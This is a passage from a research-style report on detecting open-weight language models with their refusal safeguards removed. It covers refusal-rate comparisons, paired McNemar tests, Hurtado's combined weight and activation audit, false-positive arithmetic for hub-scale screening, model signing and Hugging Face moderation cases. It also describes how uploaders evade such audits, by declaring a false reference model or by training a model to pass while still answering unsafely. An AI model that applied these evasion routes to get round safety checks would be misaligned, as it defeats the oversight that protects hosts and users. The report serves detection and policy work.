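Agnihotri and colleagues also had models classify their own answers, but the models did not reliably identify their own refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all their answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including ones that GPT-5 classified as non-refusals.

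### What the comparisons found

All three large comparisons found a wide gap between models with and without safeguards.

| Study | Models without safeguards | Official or censored models | Harmful prompts | Classifier | Answered, without safeguards | Answered, official or censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 20 | 5 | 50 | GPT-5 | 80.0% | 19.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | 84 | 22 | 55 | 227 phrases | 69.3% | 23.1% |
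| Young | 8 | 10 | 972 | WildGuard | 93.6% | 19.8% |

The 80.0% figure comes from the journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Other work cites the preprint's figure of 74.1%. The study chose its 20 models by a rule that favoured large, recent ones from different families, so the average does not describe a typical upload.

In Young's results, the test separated every published abliterated model from every official release, which is an AUROC of 1. The eight abliterated models refused 6.4% of the prompts on average, so their individual rates add up to 51.2% and none of them can have refused more than that. The most permissive official release, an older Mistral Small, refused 55.7%. However, the sample of eight was small, and the comparison was easy because the intact group contained no fine-tunes or merges by other people.

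The 42 models that Young made himself are harder to identify, because he used several methods and limited how much each edit could change the model. Across all 420 possible pairs of one abliterated and one official model, the abliterated one refused less in 397, so the AUROC is about 0.95. That is still high, but eight of the 42 refused more often than the permissive Mistral release, so any threshold that avoids flagging that release would also miss those eight.

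One of those eight is an abliterated Gemma 4 that refused 90.1% of the prompts, compared with 89.3% for the official release. Young published it on Hugging Face with the editing tool's name in its title, so a keyword search would flag it. A behavioural test correctly clears it because its safeguards still work.

The study by Lin and colleagues has the smallest gap, probably in part because of how it classified answers. It searched their full text for 227 phrases, so any disclaimer could get an answer counted as a refusal. The study's harm scores support this explanation. For prompts about hate and violence, the phrase search counted 46.7% of the uncensored models' answers as refusals, yet the average harm score for those prompts was 4.47 out of 5. An actual refusal should score close to 1, but if the average covers every answer, the supposed refusals must have averaged about 3.9 even if all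 the other answers scored 5.

### What "confirmed" means for the 84 models

Lin and colleagues report that all 84 models were "indeed uncensored", but they don't say what share of the prompts a model had to answer to count as uncensored. The models answered 69.3% of the prompts on average, so at least one answered 69.3% or less, and a cut-off that all 84 met can't be higher than that.

The lowest compliance rate among the 84 models was probably much lower than the average. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the modified models' compliance rates had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 11.4 percentage points. If the 84 models' rates varied as much, the lowest would be expected to be a little over 40%. One official model in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* answered 39% of the harmful prompts. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, so their numbers aren't strictly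 comparable, but a cut-off near 40% would barely separate a confirmed uncensored model from an official release with weak safeguards.

The sample was also only partly random. Lin and colleagues randomly picked 12 uncensored models for each of four ways of making them, 48 in all, and then added the models those 48 were derived from. So 36 of the 84 were apparently parents of other models in the test. This is sensible for comparing parents with offspring, but it does not show what share of all 11,598 flagged models would pass.

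The exact size of the censored comparison group is uncertain. With five prompts in each category, 22 models would give 110 answers per category, but no whole number out of 110 equals the published 23.57% for illegal activity. That rate matches 33 out of 140, and all the other published rates for the group also fit 140 answers, which would mean 28 models. The difference hardly affects the conclusion.

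### Why answering harmful prompts doesn't prove removal

Even when nobody has removed their safeguards after release, official models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful prompts. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 39% of the prompts, while the other four official models averaged about 14%. DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen model on text from its larger R1. The official models Young tested answered between 10.1% and 44.3%, and an official Mistral model answered 95% in Messenger's small test.

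Pretrained-only models, which just continue text, can score high on harmful-prompt tests without being helpful. Such a model may respond to a request by adding three more in the same style, and a search for refusal phrases will count that as compliance.

A model can also fail the test because fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its refusals, as in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. Its users face some of the same risk, so a host might still want to know about it. But its makers would have good reason to object if the host labelled it deliberately uncensored.

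The choice of prompts can make these problems better or worse. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the official models answered almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, including fraud, while the modified models answered more than 75% of them. The official models answered about 30% of the misinformation prompts based on European rules. Prompts that intact models often answer can't reveal much about whether someone has removed a safeguard, so a test of requests that nearly all official releases refuse should better separate modified models from official ones.

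### Testing a model against its original

A paired test compares the suspect model with its reference model instead of using a fixed threshold. The tester gives both models the same prompts, with the same settings, and looks at the prompts on which they differ.

Suppose a reference model and a suspect model receive the same 100 harmful prompts. Both refuse 40, both answer 35, the reference model alone refuses 22, and the suspect model alone refuses 3. The reference model's compliance rate is 38% and the suspect's is 57%. The suspect's rate would not prove much on its own, but the two models disagree on 25 prompts, and if the differences were due only to chance, those 25 should split roughly evenly. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 3 would then be about 1 in 6,400. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Young used to compare each edited model with its original.

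In the same results, the reference model refused 62 prompts and the suspect still refuses 40 of them, so the suspect has kept about 65% of the original refusals. An advantage of this measure over the plain compliance rate is that it excludes prompts the reference model would have answered anyway.

Comparing each model with its original corrects mistakes that any single refusal-rate threshold must make. One of Young's abliterated versions of Olmo 3.1 refused 65.0% of the prompts, while the unmodified Mistral Small refused 55.7%, so any threshold that flags the Olmo version also flags Mistral Small. The original Olmo refused 84.1%, which means the abliterated version's refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points. Mistral Small shows no drop because it is itself an original.

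With enough prompts, however, the test will detect differences too small to matter. Two of Young's abliterated Mistral models had refusal rates 2.9 points apart, and with 972 prompts even that difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Almost any fine-tune changes a model's behaviour a little, so a host would need to decide how large a drop in refusal rate deserves attention. None of these studies measured how much ordinary fine-tunes on a hub typically lower that rate.

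A paired test also can't show why refusals fell, and its result depends on choosing the right reference model. If someone has trained a pretrained-only model on conversations without refusals, comparing it with the original pretrained-only version should show no drop in refusals, while comparing it with the official chat model of the same size would make it look as if its safeguards had been thoroughly removed.

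Harmless prompts can add a useful second comparison. Official models sometimes refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Young included 350 harmless prompts, and 41 of his 42 abliterated models refused clearly fewer of them than their originals did. The exception was the Gemma 4 model whose edit had failed. This comparison requires no harmful text, but Young did not try it on ordinary fine-tunes, which might also refuse fewer harmless requests.

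### Averages can hide a missing safeguard

A model can lose its refusals in just one area, for example because its maker wanted explicit fiction or help with hacking. An overall compliance rate is poor at detecting this. In a test with 11 equal categories, going from refusing every prompt in one category to refusing none raises the overall rate by only about 9 percentage points.

In practice the rise would be smaller, because the censored models tested by Lin and colleagues already answered 30.0% of the malware prompts. If such a model began to answer all of them and otherwise stayed the same, its overall rate would rise from 23.1% to about 29.5%. That is well within the range of official releases, even though the model would now write malware on request.

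The share of prompts that real models answer varies greatly by category. The uncensored models in the same study answered 89.0% of the malware prompts, but 52.6% of those asking for personal financial advice and 39.8% of those asking for adult content. The phrase search may account for some of the low figures. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which used GPT-5 as the judge, modified DeepSeek models answered 50% of the general prompts and 80% of those based on European rules.

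Two models can have similar overall refusal rates but refuse different prompts. In Young's tests of two official Gemma releases, Gemma 2 refused 88.3% of the 972 prompts and Gemma 4 refused 89.3%. But Gemma 4's refusal rate was 27 percentage points higher on the 200 prompts about malicious code and nearly 6 points lower on the other 772. The two models' results differed on 148 prompts.

Interpreting results by category requires more prompts than most tests use. With five per category, a single answer changes a category's rate by 20 points. Suppose a tester flags any model that answers all five prompts in at least one category, and an intact model has a 30% chance of answering each prompt. That model has a 0.24% chance of answering all five in a given category, and about a 2.6% chance of doing so in at least one of the 11 categories. Among 1,000 such models, the rule would wrongly flag about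 26, which could easily exceed the number of stripped models tested alongside them. If each category had 20 prompts and a model had to answer all of them to be flagged, the rule would almost never flag an intact model, but the test would need 220 prompts instead of 55.

### The time it takes

Every added prompt costs time, on top of the 13 machine-years or so needed just to install 700,000 models at ten minutes each.

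Generating answers to 55 prompts would add about four minutes per model. This estimate is based on DreamFast's test, which took 12 hours in total to run 400 prompts on each of 23 small Gemma variants, or a little under five seconds per answer. Installation and answers together would then take about 19 machine-years, which 100 machines could finish in about ten weeks. With 220 prompts, the total rises to about 36 machine-years. Larger models would take longer, as would reasoning models that write several pages before they answer. Neither total includes the time a guard model or a judge needs to read the results.

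## How reliable is the best combined test, and could a hub run it on every upload?

Comparing weights and measuring activations fail on different models, so using both should catch more stripped models than using either alone. Hurtado's audit therefore combines the rank-one share E1, which measures how concentrated a model's weight difference is, with the refusal gap ρ, which measures how much of the official release's separation between harmful and harmless prompts the model has kept.

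### Adding two scores

E1 and ρ have different scales and point in opposite directions, since a stripped model should have a high E1 and a low ρ. Hurtado therefore reverses the sign of ρ and standardises both numbers. Standardising a number means subtracting the average for a population of models and dividing by that population's standard deviation. The result, written z, is the number of standard deviations a model lies above or below the average. The audit's score is the sum:

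s = z(−ρ) + z(E1)

For example, suppose that both measures average 0.6 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for ρ and 0.25 for E1. Four invented models would then score as follows:

| Model | ρ | E1 | z(−ρ) | z(E1) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary abliteration | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| refusal removed along several directions | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| harmless merge | 0.90 | 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
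| harmless fine-tune | 0.90 | 0.40 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Flagging every model with a ρ below 0.5 would miss the second model, and flagging every model with an E1 of 0.5 or more would wrongly flag the merge. A threshold of 0.5 on the sum classifies all four models correctly.

Hurtado's real models show a similar pattern. The rule for ρ caught 63% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, while the rule for E1 caught 90% and wrongly flagged 22%. Many models that ρ misses had their refusal removed along several directions, or decide to refuse while reasoning. Their weight differences are still concentrated, so E1 remains high. Conversely, when a harmless model's edit happens to be concentrated, a normal ρ lowers its combined score.

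Hurtado also cites the correlation of −0.41 between the two measures as a sign that they complement each other. The correlation is far from −1, which leaves room for one measure to correct the other. Its negative sign is not evidence of this, because stripped models have a low ρ and a high E1, so any two working tests of this kind would correlate negatively.

When the scores are added, a very high E1 can outweigh a normal ρ. Hurtado reports that the sum flags the model he edited at right angles to the refusal direction, even though that model still refused harmful requests. He counts this as a strength, but it is a false alarm for a host that wants to know which models have stopped refusing.

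### From 273 models to 94

Hurtado began with a registry of 273 public models, which included both abliterations and harmless derivatives. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own larger model. To score each model, he downloaded its full weights, generated answers and ran both measurements on one workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. He scored 71 models, and says he stopped there because of computing time rather than the results.

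Hurtado removed any chain of thought from the 71 models' answers to harmful prompts, then used a guard model, Qwen3Guard, to label each model from its answers. Qwen3Guard classified 57 as uncensored. Hurtado left out the other 14, which still refused, and added 37 harmless derivatives (26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models), for an evaluation set of 94.

Leaving out the 14 failed abliterations probably made the test easier. They are difficult cases for the audit because their weights were edited but the models still refuse. Hurtado doesn't publish scores for them. At its best threshold, the audit wrongly flagged five of the 37 harmless models, or 14%. If it had also flagged all 14 failed edits, the false positive rate would have been 19 out of 51, or 37%. That is the worst case, and some of the 14 may have had edits too slight for the audit to detect.

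The labels also depend on a single guard model. To check them, Hurtado ran Granite Guardian, a guard model from another developer, on stored answers from 59 of the models. The two guards agreed on 55. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. Chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement, so κ is a fairer summary than the raw 93%. Three of the four disagreements were over models that complied without writing anything Granite Guardian classified as harmful. They arose because the first guard detects refusal, while Granite Guardian detects harm.

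So the choice of guard doesn't seem to have distorted the labels much. But both guards labeled the same answers, which Hurtado had cut off at 256 tokens, and he left checks by human readers to future work. He tuned and graded the audit against a guard's labels, so at best it can predict those labels. Its advantage is that, once someone has set the threshold, it can do this without generating any answers.

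### Results on familiar and unfamiliar families

Hurtado calculated the audit's AUROC by scoring all 94 models together. For the other figures, he set the threshold using all the families except one, applied it to the family he had left out, and repeated this for each family. He chose the threshold with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of stripped models caught and the share of harmless models cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

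| Test | AUROC, all models | Stripped models caught, unseen families | Harmless models flagged, unseen families | Balanced accuracy, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and ρ combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| ρ alone | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| E1 alone | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| AMS, compared with a baseline | 0.66 | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |
| AMS, basic scan | not given | 35% | 6% | not given |

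The combined test's improvement over E1 is clearest in the unseen families, where it caught 90% of the stripped models and E1 caught 72%, while both wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless models. The difference in AUROC is less convincing, at 0.04 with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 0.005. A more flexible formula, with weights for the two measures fitted to the data, did no better than the plain sum.

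With a single threshold for all 94 models, the audit missed four of the 57 whose safeguards had been removed. Hurtado's abstract gives this number next to the results for unseen families, but a 90% detection rate would mean about six misses. The four were ordinary abliterations, not the multi-direction edits or reasoning models that one would expect to be harder to detect, and he doesn't explain why the audit missed them.

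AMS, Messenger's activation scanner, did poorly on the same models. Its basic scan missed nearly two thirds of the stripped ones, and comparing each model with a stored baseline raised detection to only 42%. This test may be a little unfair to AMS, because Hurtado describes the comparison as using the size of the separation, whereas Messenger's full version also checks whether the direction has rotated.

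The small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from 81% to 96% for the audit's detection rate on unseen families, and from 3% to 22% for its false positive rate. Some of the families counted as unseen are also related to each other, because the models that DeepSeek distilled are themselves Qwen models. When Hurtado held out one of these two groups, closely related models in the other could still have helped set the threshold.

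The harmless models don't cover everything that people upload, either. None had extra safety training, which E1 can't distinguish from the removal of refusal, and Hurtado acknowledges that this makes his false positive rate optimistic. He also seems to have chosen the harmless models by the kind of edit their makers had made, rather than by how they answered harmful prompts. Some could have lost part of their refusal by accident during fine-tuning, and flagging those would not be entirely wrong.

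### Why most flags would be wrong

On a hub where nearly every model is intact, a false positive rate of 11% means that most flagged models are false alarms. Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads, of which 1,000 (1%) are stripped. At Hurtado's rates for unseen families, the audit correctly flags 900 of the stripped models and misses 100. It also flags 11% of the 99,000 intact models, or 10,890. Fewer than 8% of the 11,790 flagged models are therefore stripped.

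| Share of uploads stripped | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,989 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 10,890 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

One per cent is a realistic figure for models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of such models in late September 2026, according to research by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The hub had 2.96 million public model repositories in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, which puts the advertised share at just under 1%. The share among language models alone would be higher, because the 2.96 million include other kinds of model, such as image generators and speech recognisers.

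But a hub can find models openly labeled as stripped of safeguards without an elaborate audit. It would want the audit for unlabeled models, on which the audit is least efficient. Nobody knows how many of those are stripped, but if the share is 0.1%, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Uncertainty about the false positive rate matters more here than uncertainty about detection. If 1% of uploads were stripped, 23% of flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 3%, the lower end of Hurtado's interval. At a rate of 22%, the upper end, only 4% would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Testing 37 harmless models can't establish a rate that low. An auditor would need to test about 330 harmless models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of it.

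The calculation may also be too pessimistic. Hurtado's harmless models were all fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned versions, which change the weights a good deal, but many real uploads are exact copies of an official release. Such a copy has no weight difference and a ρ of 1, so the audit should not flag it. The more of these copies a hub receives, the lower its overall false positive rate will be.

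The absolute number of false alarms is less daunting. By theCUBE Research's figures, Hugging Face gained about 530,000 model repositories between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. If every one were a language model and the audit could handle them all, it would produce about 270 false flags and 22 correct ones a day. At 15 minutes per flag, checking them would take around ten full-time reviewers. The Qwen family alone grew by about 180 to 210 repositories a day, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, and would produce about 22 false flags and two correct ones a day.

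Testing the models already on the hub would be a bigger job. That report counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives alone. At the same rates, the test would wrongly flag about 16,500 of these and correctly flag about 1,400.

### Checking in stages

A hub can reduce the work by using tests that need little compute to decide which models get the more demanding ones. The process below is inferred from the evidence on each method, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

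| Stage | What the hub needs | What the stage can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | model cards, configuration files, declared parents, a list of known stripped models | which models advertise removal, and which descend from a known stripped model |
| Weights | full-precision files and a trusted official release | whether the upload is an exact copy, and how concentrated any change is |
| Activations | hardware that can load the model, paired prompts, stored measurements of the official release | how much of the separation along the refusal direction remains |
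| Prompts | a few hundred harmful prompts, time to generate answers, a guard model or judge | whether the model still refuses |
| Human review | trained reviewers, a written rule, a way for uploaders to object | what the host should do about the model |

Hubs already check every upload for other problems. Hugging Face runs every file through a malware scanner each time someone changes a repository, according to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*. The security company Protect AI also searches model files on the site for dangerous code. By April 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories, by its own count in *4M Models Scanned*. These scanners read files without running the model, and the metadata and weight stages could work the same way.

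The metadata stage could combine keywords with a graph of models and datasets like the one Lin and colleagues built. It would mainly help the later stages by identifying the likely parent model. If an uploader advertises that a model's refusal has been removed, the model can skip to the prompt test, since the only remaining doubt is whether the removal worked.

The weight stage suits a hub better than an outside auditor, because the hub already has both models and an auditor would have to download them. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site splits large files into unique chunks for storage, so it should be able to recognise an identical file with very little computation. For models that have changed, DreamFast's comparison of Gemma variants took a little over two minutes each on an ordinary processor. At that speed, about four machines could check 2,500 small models a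 day. Larger models would take longer, and the timing may not include everything that E1 requires.

The weight stage should clear only exact copies of official releases and quantised copies that the hub can reproduce from an intact parent. Every other model needs both E1 and ρ measured. If the hub measured ρ only for models with a high E1 and flagged only those that failed both tests, it would lose the models that one measure misses and the other catches, which are the reason for combining them. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, a rule that catches 90% of stripped models followed by one that catches 63% would catch only 57% overall.

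Measuring activations takes more computing because the hub has to load and run the model. Hurtado's paired-prompt method runs 1,000 prompts through each candidate once. The hub can measure the official release in advance and reuse the result for all its derivatives. A small model fits on one graphics card, but the largest open-weight models need several. A hub might reasonably limit this stage to models that many people download.

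Prompt tests take the most computing time, so they belong near the end, where they can correct most of the audit's false alarms. Suppose such a test catches 95% of stripped models and wrongly flags 2% of intact ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the audit's. Of the 11,790 models flagged in the example above, it would still flag 855 stripped ones and 218 intact ones. About 80% of the remaining flags would be correct, compared with under 8% before. At about 14 minutes per small model to install it and collect its answers, testing the flagged models would take 115 machine-days, while testing all 100,000 would take 970.

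It is optimistic to assume that the mistakes are unrelated, because a fine-tune that has accidentally lost some of its refusal could fail every stage. The 2% is also a guess, because the published comparisons mostly tested official releases. A hub most needs to know how often a prompt test wrongly flags other people's harmless fine-tunes.

People still have to decide what a confirmed flag means. Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to review rather than rejection, and his audit reports E1 and ρ separately so that a reviewer can see what caused the flag. Reviewers also need a written rule about missing refusal behaviour itself. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it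 for those purposes. Without a specific rule, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

### Which model to compare with

Both parts of the audit measure a difference from a reference model, so the result depends on having the right one. Accidentally using the wrong reference does not necessarily make the audit fail. Hurtado reports that when he compared the abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained-only version, E1 fell to 0.77 but the audit still detected the model. He gives only E1 for this test, though, and ρ could be more sensitive to such a mistake. A pretrained-only model may separate harmful from harmless prompts weakly or in another direction, which would make it a poor reference for measuring refusal.

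A deliberately false declaration is much more damaging. An uploader who can choose the reference can pick one that makes the difference look harmless, and both measures then become meaningless. Hurtado tried this with two abliterated models, and both passed. He concludes that a hub shouldn't accept a reference just because the uploader names it.

His proposed remedy is for publishers to sign their releases. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file gives a different hash. The publisher calculates the hashes of its model files and signs them with a private key that only it holds. NVIDIA explains in its guide to the method that anyone can then use a public certificate to confirm that the signature is the publisher's and the files haven't changed. An auditor can check the signature first to confirm that the reference is the official release.

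The technology for signing models exists. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced OpenSSF Model Signing, a common format developed with an industry group for open-source software security. IBM signs its Granite models and publishes instructions for checking them. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, although *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing the check at download is still manual. Google (2025) recommends checking signatures when a model reaches a hub, before anyone deploys it, and before anyone trains it further.

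Signing keys can be stolen or misused. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a partial solution in which each signer gets a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model, and the signature goes into a log that the company can monitor. A rogue employee then couldn't release a model in the company's name without leaving a record.

A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the files haven't changed since signing, but it doesn't show that the model refuses anything. Under a scheme outlined by OpenSSF, the hub would sign every upload with the uploader's account identity and display a "signed" status. A stripped model could correctly receive that status too. To use signatures in the audit, a hub would need a list of publishers whose signatures count as official, and access controls that stop other accounts from signing on their behalf.

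A signature also doesn't prove that one model descends from another. An uploader could declare a genuine, signed release as the parent even if it has little to do with the uploaded model. The hub could guard against this by ignoring the declaration and finding the closest official release itself. It could collect those releases now from the publishers' own accounts, without waiting for every publisher to adopt signing. Hurtado suggests running the audit on the declared parent too, to see whether someone has already removed its safeguards, but he hasn't tested this.

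The audit compares a model with a related public one, so it could not cover a model that a company trains from scratch and publishes in only one version, or a derivative whose parent was never public. For those models, a hub would have to rely on prompts or on a scan such as AMS that needs no reference.

### Models made to pass

Even with the correct reference, a determined uploader can get past the audit. Hurtado showed that an owner with full access to a small Qwen model could train it to pass while it still gave unsafe answers. In *Cleave*, a November 2026 preprint, Huang, Huang and colleagues report that models whose safeguards they had selectively removed passed existing checks, while their own audit made no errors on 44 public checkpoints.

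A perfect score on 44 models is encouraging, but it says little about how the test would perform on a hub. Even if all 44 had been harmless, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, if 1% of uploads had their safeguards removed, most flags would be wrong. The result also comes from the team that designed the audit, and other researchers haven't yet had time to look for its weaknesses.

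Hurtado demonstrated the effect on one small model, and he found no sign that ordinary fine-tuning produces it by accident. His 57 stripped models came from people who published them openly and mostly had no reason to disguise what they had done. If hubs began to act on the audit's flags, some uploaders would have a reason to disguise their changes, and the 90% detection rate would probably fall.

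## What have hosts done with these models?

Hugging Face appears to have no published rule against uploading models with their safeguards removed. Even with a perfect detector, its moderators would therefore have to decide whether a flagged model breaks some other rule. In October 2026, they took down at least one model that had been stripped of its safeguards, but the company gave no public reason and left similar models online.

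### What Hugging Face's policy prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an entry in the independent archive ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded no change to it up to 21 October 2026. Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face by then.

The policy calls clear violations "restricted content" and allows immediate action against them. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the two clauses most relevant to models whose safeguards have been removed. One covers "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other covers "Content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". None of the clauses that ConductAtlas reproduces mentions refusal.

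An older version, from August 2023, listed 18 kinds of restricted content, none of which covered removed safeguards either. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of how hosts police AI models, reprints the list. The closest entry bans proxies used to get around a service provider's restrictions. A proxy relays requests to someone else's service, but a model stripped of its safeguards runs on the user's own machine.

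The first of the two current clauses depends on what the uploader designed the model to do. The second could be read more broadly, since a stripped model that writes malware on request does generate malicious code. But many official releases would also break the rule on that reading. The censored models that Lin and colleagues tested answered 30.0% of malware prompts.

Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could judge a model by: what its developer intended, what people have done with it, and what they could do with it. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. A model's name and card are evidence of intent. A low refusal gap or a high compliance rate is evidence only of what people could do with the model, so it wouldn't show that the model breaks a rule about what models are designed to do. To act on these test results, a host would need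 a rule about potential use, which Gorwa and Veale point out is much harder to assess than stated intentions.

Another clause may fit stripped models better than either of the rules on cyberattacks. It requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a language model's refusals makes it more likely to write terrorist propaganda, which is hard to reconcile with minimising that risk. There seems to be no reported case of Hugging Face applying the clause this way. ConductAtlas's title for the clause refers to Australian users, so Hugging Face may have added it to comply with Australian law.

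Hugging Face can remove abliterated models without a specific clause against them, because it reserves the power to moderate content outside the categories its policy lists. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no criteria or procedure for using that power, so the company could remove all of these models or leave them all up.

### Reports, labels and gates

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, any logged-in user can report a model by choosing a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and adding a description. The site then opens a public discussion on the model's page, where the uploader can reply. The company asks uploaders to make reasonable efforts to deal with such reports themselves.

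Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, lists four measures the company considers when users flag a model as high-risk, and also describes a warning label. These five measures differ in who has to act.

| Measure | Who applies it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" label | the author, sometimes at another user's suggestion | visitors must click through a warning to see the page |
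| gating | normally the author, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | users must request access before they can download the files |
| lower visibility | Hugging Face | the model is less prominent in the trending list and in feeds |
| making the model private | the author, at Hugging Face's request | the public loses access |
| disabling access | Hugging Face | the files are no longer available from the site |

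Under the current policy, the host can also suspend or close the uploader's account. It can still take the milder step of making a model less visible, judging by ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*.

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* tells model authors to add the label themselves, by putting a tag in the card's metadata. Other people can propose the label, but it appears only if the author accepts. Lin and colleagues found it on 1,916 of the 11,598 models they counted as uncensored (16.52%) and took this as a measure of the platform's moderation, but it measures how often authors added or accepted the label.

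Hugging Face staff sometimes propose adding a warning label to an uploader's model, as one employee did in no-mad's *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. Staff may therefore have proposed some of the 1,916 labels, but nobody has published how many. The 16.52% is better read as the share of uploaders who agreed to a warning, perhaps mostly on their own initiative.

Hugging Face also introduced the label for a different purpose, which was to help people avoid violent and sexual content they hadn't asked for. A detector that used the label as a sign of removed safeguards would wrongly flag some intact models, such as those labeled because they write erotic fiction. It would also miss some abliterated models, such as coding assistants whose authors think nothing they produce needs the label.

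Gating likewise leaves most of the control with the uploader. Hugging Face describes it as a way for model authors to control how people use their models. By default, the site automatically approves every user who agrees to share contact details with the author. According to Hugging Face's documentation, an author who wants to choose among applicants must turn on manual review. So when a model without safeguards is gated, the uploader, who may also have removed the safeguards, normally sets the conditions and receives the users' contact details.

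### The GPT-4chan precedent

Hugging Face built its gating feature during a dispute over one model, GPT-4chan. In the summer of 2022, the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher made the model by training EleutherAI's open-weight GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used it to post over 30,000 messages on the board and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

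Kilcher removed no safeguards to make GPT-4chan, because its base model, GPT-J, was only pretrained and had no refusals to remove. Critics objected to what the model had learned from its new training data. The case still shows how the company weighed openness against harm when it had no relevant policy.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive, explained the first decision on the model's page, in the discussion that began with KCramer's *Decision to Post*. He called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said that after a lot of internal debate the company had decided to keep the model on two conditions. The model card and Kilcher's video had to warn clearly about its problems, and the widget that let visitors try the model in their browser had to stay off. Delangue argued that researchers could learn from the model, which had scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA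 benchmark.

Other users replied that the model's files were a greater danger than the widget, because someone who had them could generate and post far more messages automatically, as Kilcher had just shown. The files had already been downloaded more than a thousand times. One user suggested disabling access until Hugging Face had a way to restrict it. The company instead rushed out the gating feature it was working on and switched it on for GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale report that the company eventually blocked access completely, but by then a user had put copies on other sites.

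Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove content at its sole discretion but included little detail about when it would. Its August 2022 content policy included some clear guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it provided only for a public discussion, with no stated principles for judging them. In June 2023, Hugging Face dropped that distinction and published a list of restrictions that covered every kind of content. It also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

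### Removing a model over its licence

Hugging Face can also remove models for breaching a licence, and has done so at least once. In 2023 it took down a voice model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. Staff cited the licence of the underlying voice-conversion software, which prohibited religious and political uses. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish who had complained, because the company had redacted part of the request. They argue that the decision suppressed satire that many countries would protect.

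The same reasoning could apply to a stripped model if the official release had a licence that prohibited removing its safety measures. The 2023 policy restricted content that violated "an applicable License", and Hugging Face apparently didn't wait for a legal notice from the rights holder. Relying on the licence would also avoid arguments about the uploader's intent, because the edit itself would be the breach. But two models with the same safeguards removed could get different treatment because their original developers had chosen different licences. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose from many licences or write their own, so moderators would have to check the licence of each parent model.

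### The October 2026 takedown

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The version's name described it as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker reported the removal in the newsletter *Transformer* in November. He asked Hugging Face why it had removed this model and not others, but the company didn't respond.

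The choice of model makes some sense. Anthropic had found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and that, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. But these findings apply equally to every copy of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, and the hub still had others.

One model that stayed up came from the same account as the first. Its name also identified it as abliterated but didn't mention offensive use, and users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. The uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If moderators removed the first model because of how it behaved, we would expect them to have removed this one too, unless they considered those conditions sufficient. If they removed the first because of its marketing, the second model's plainer name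 could explain why it stayed up.

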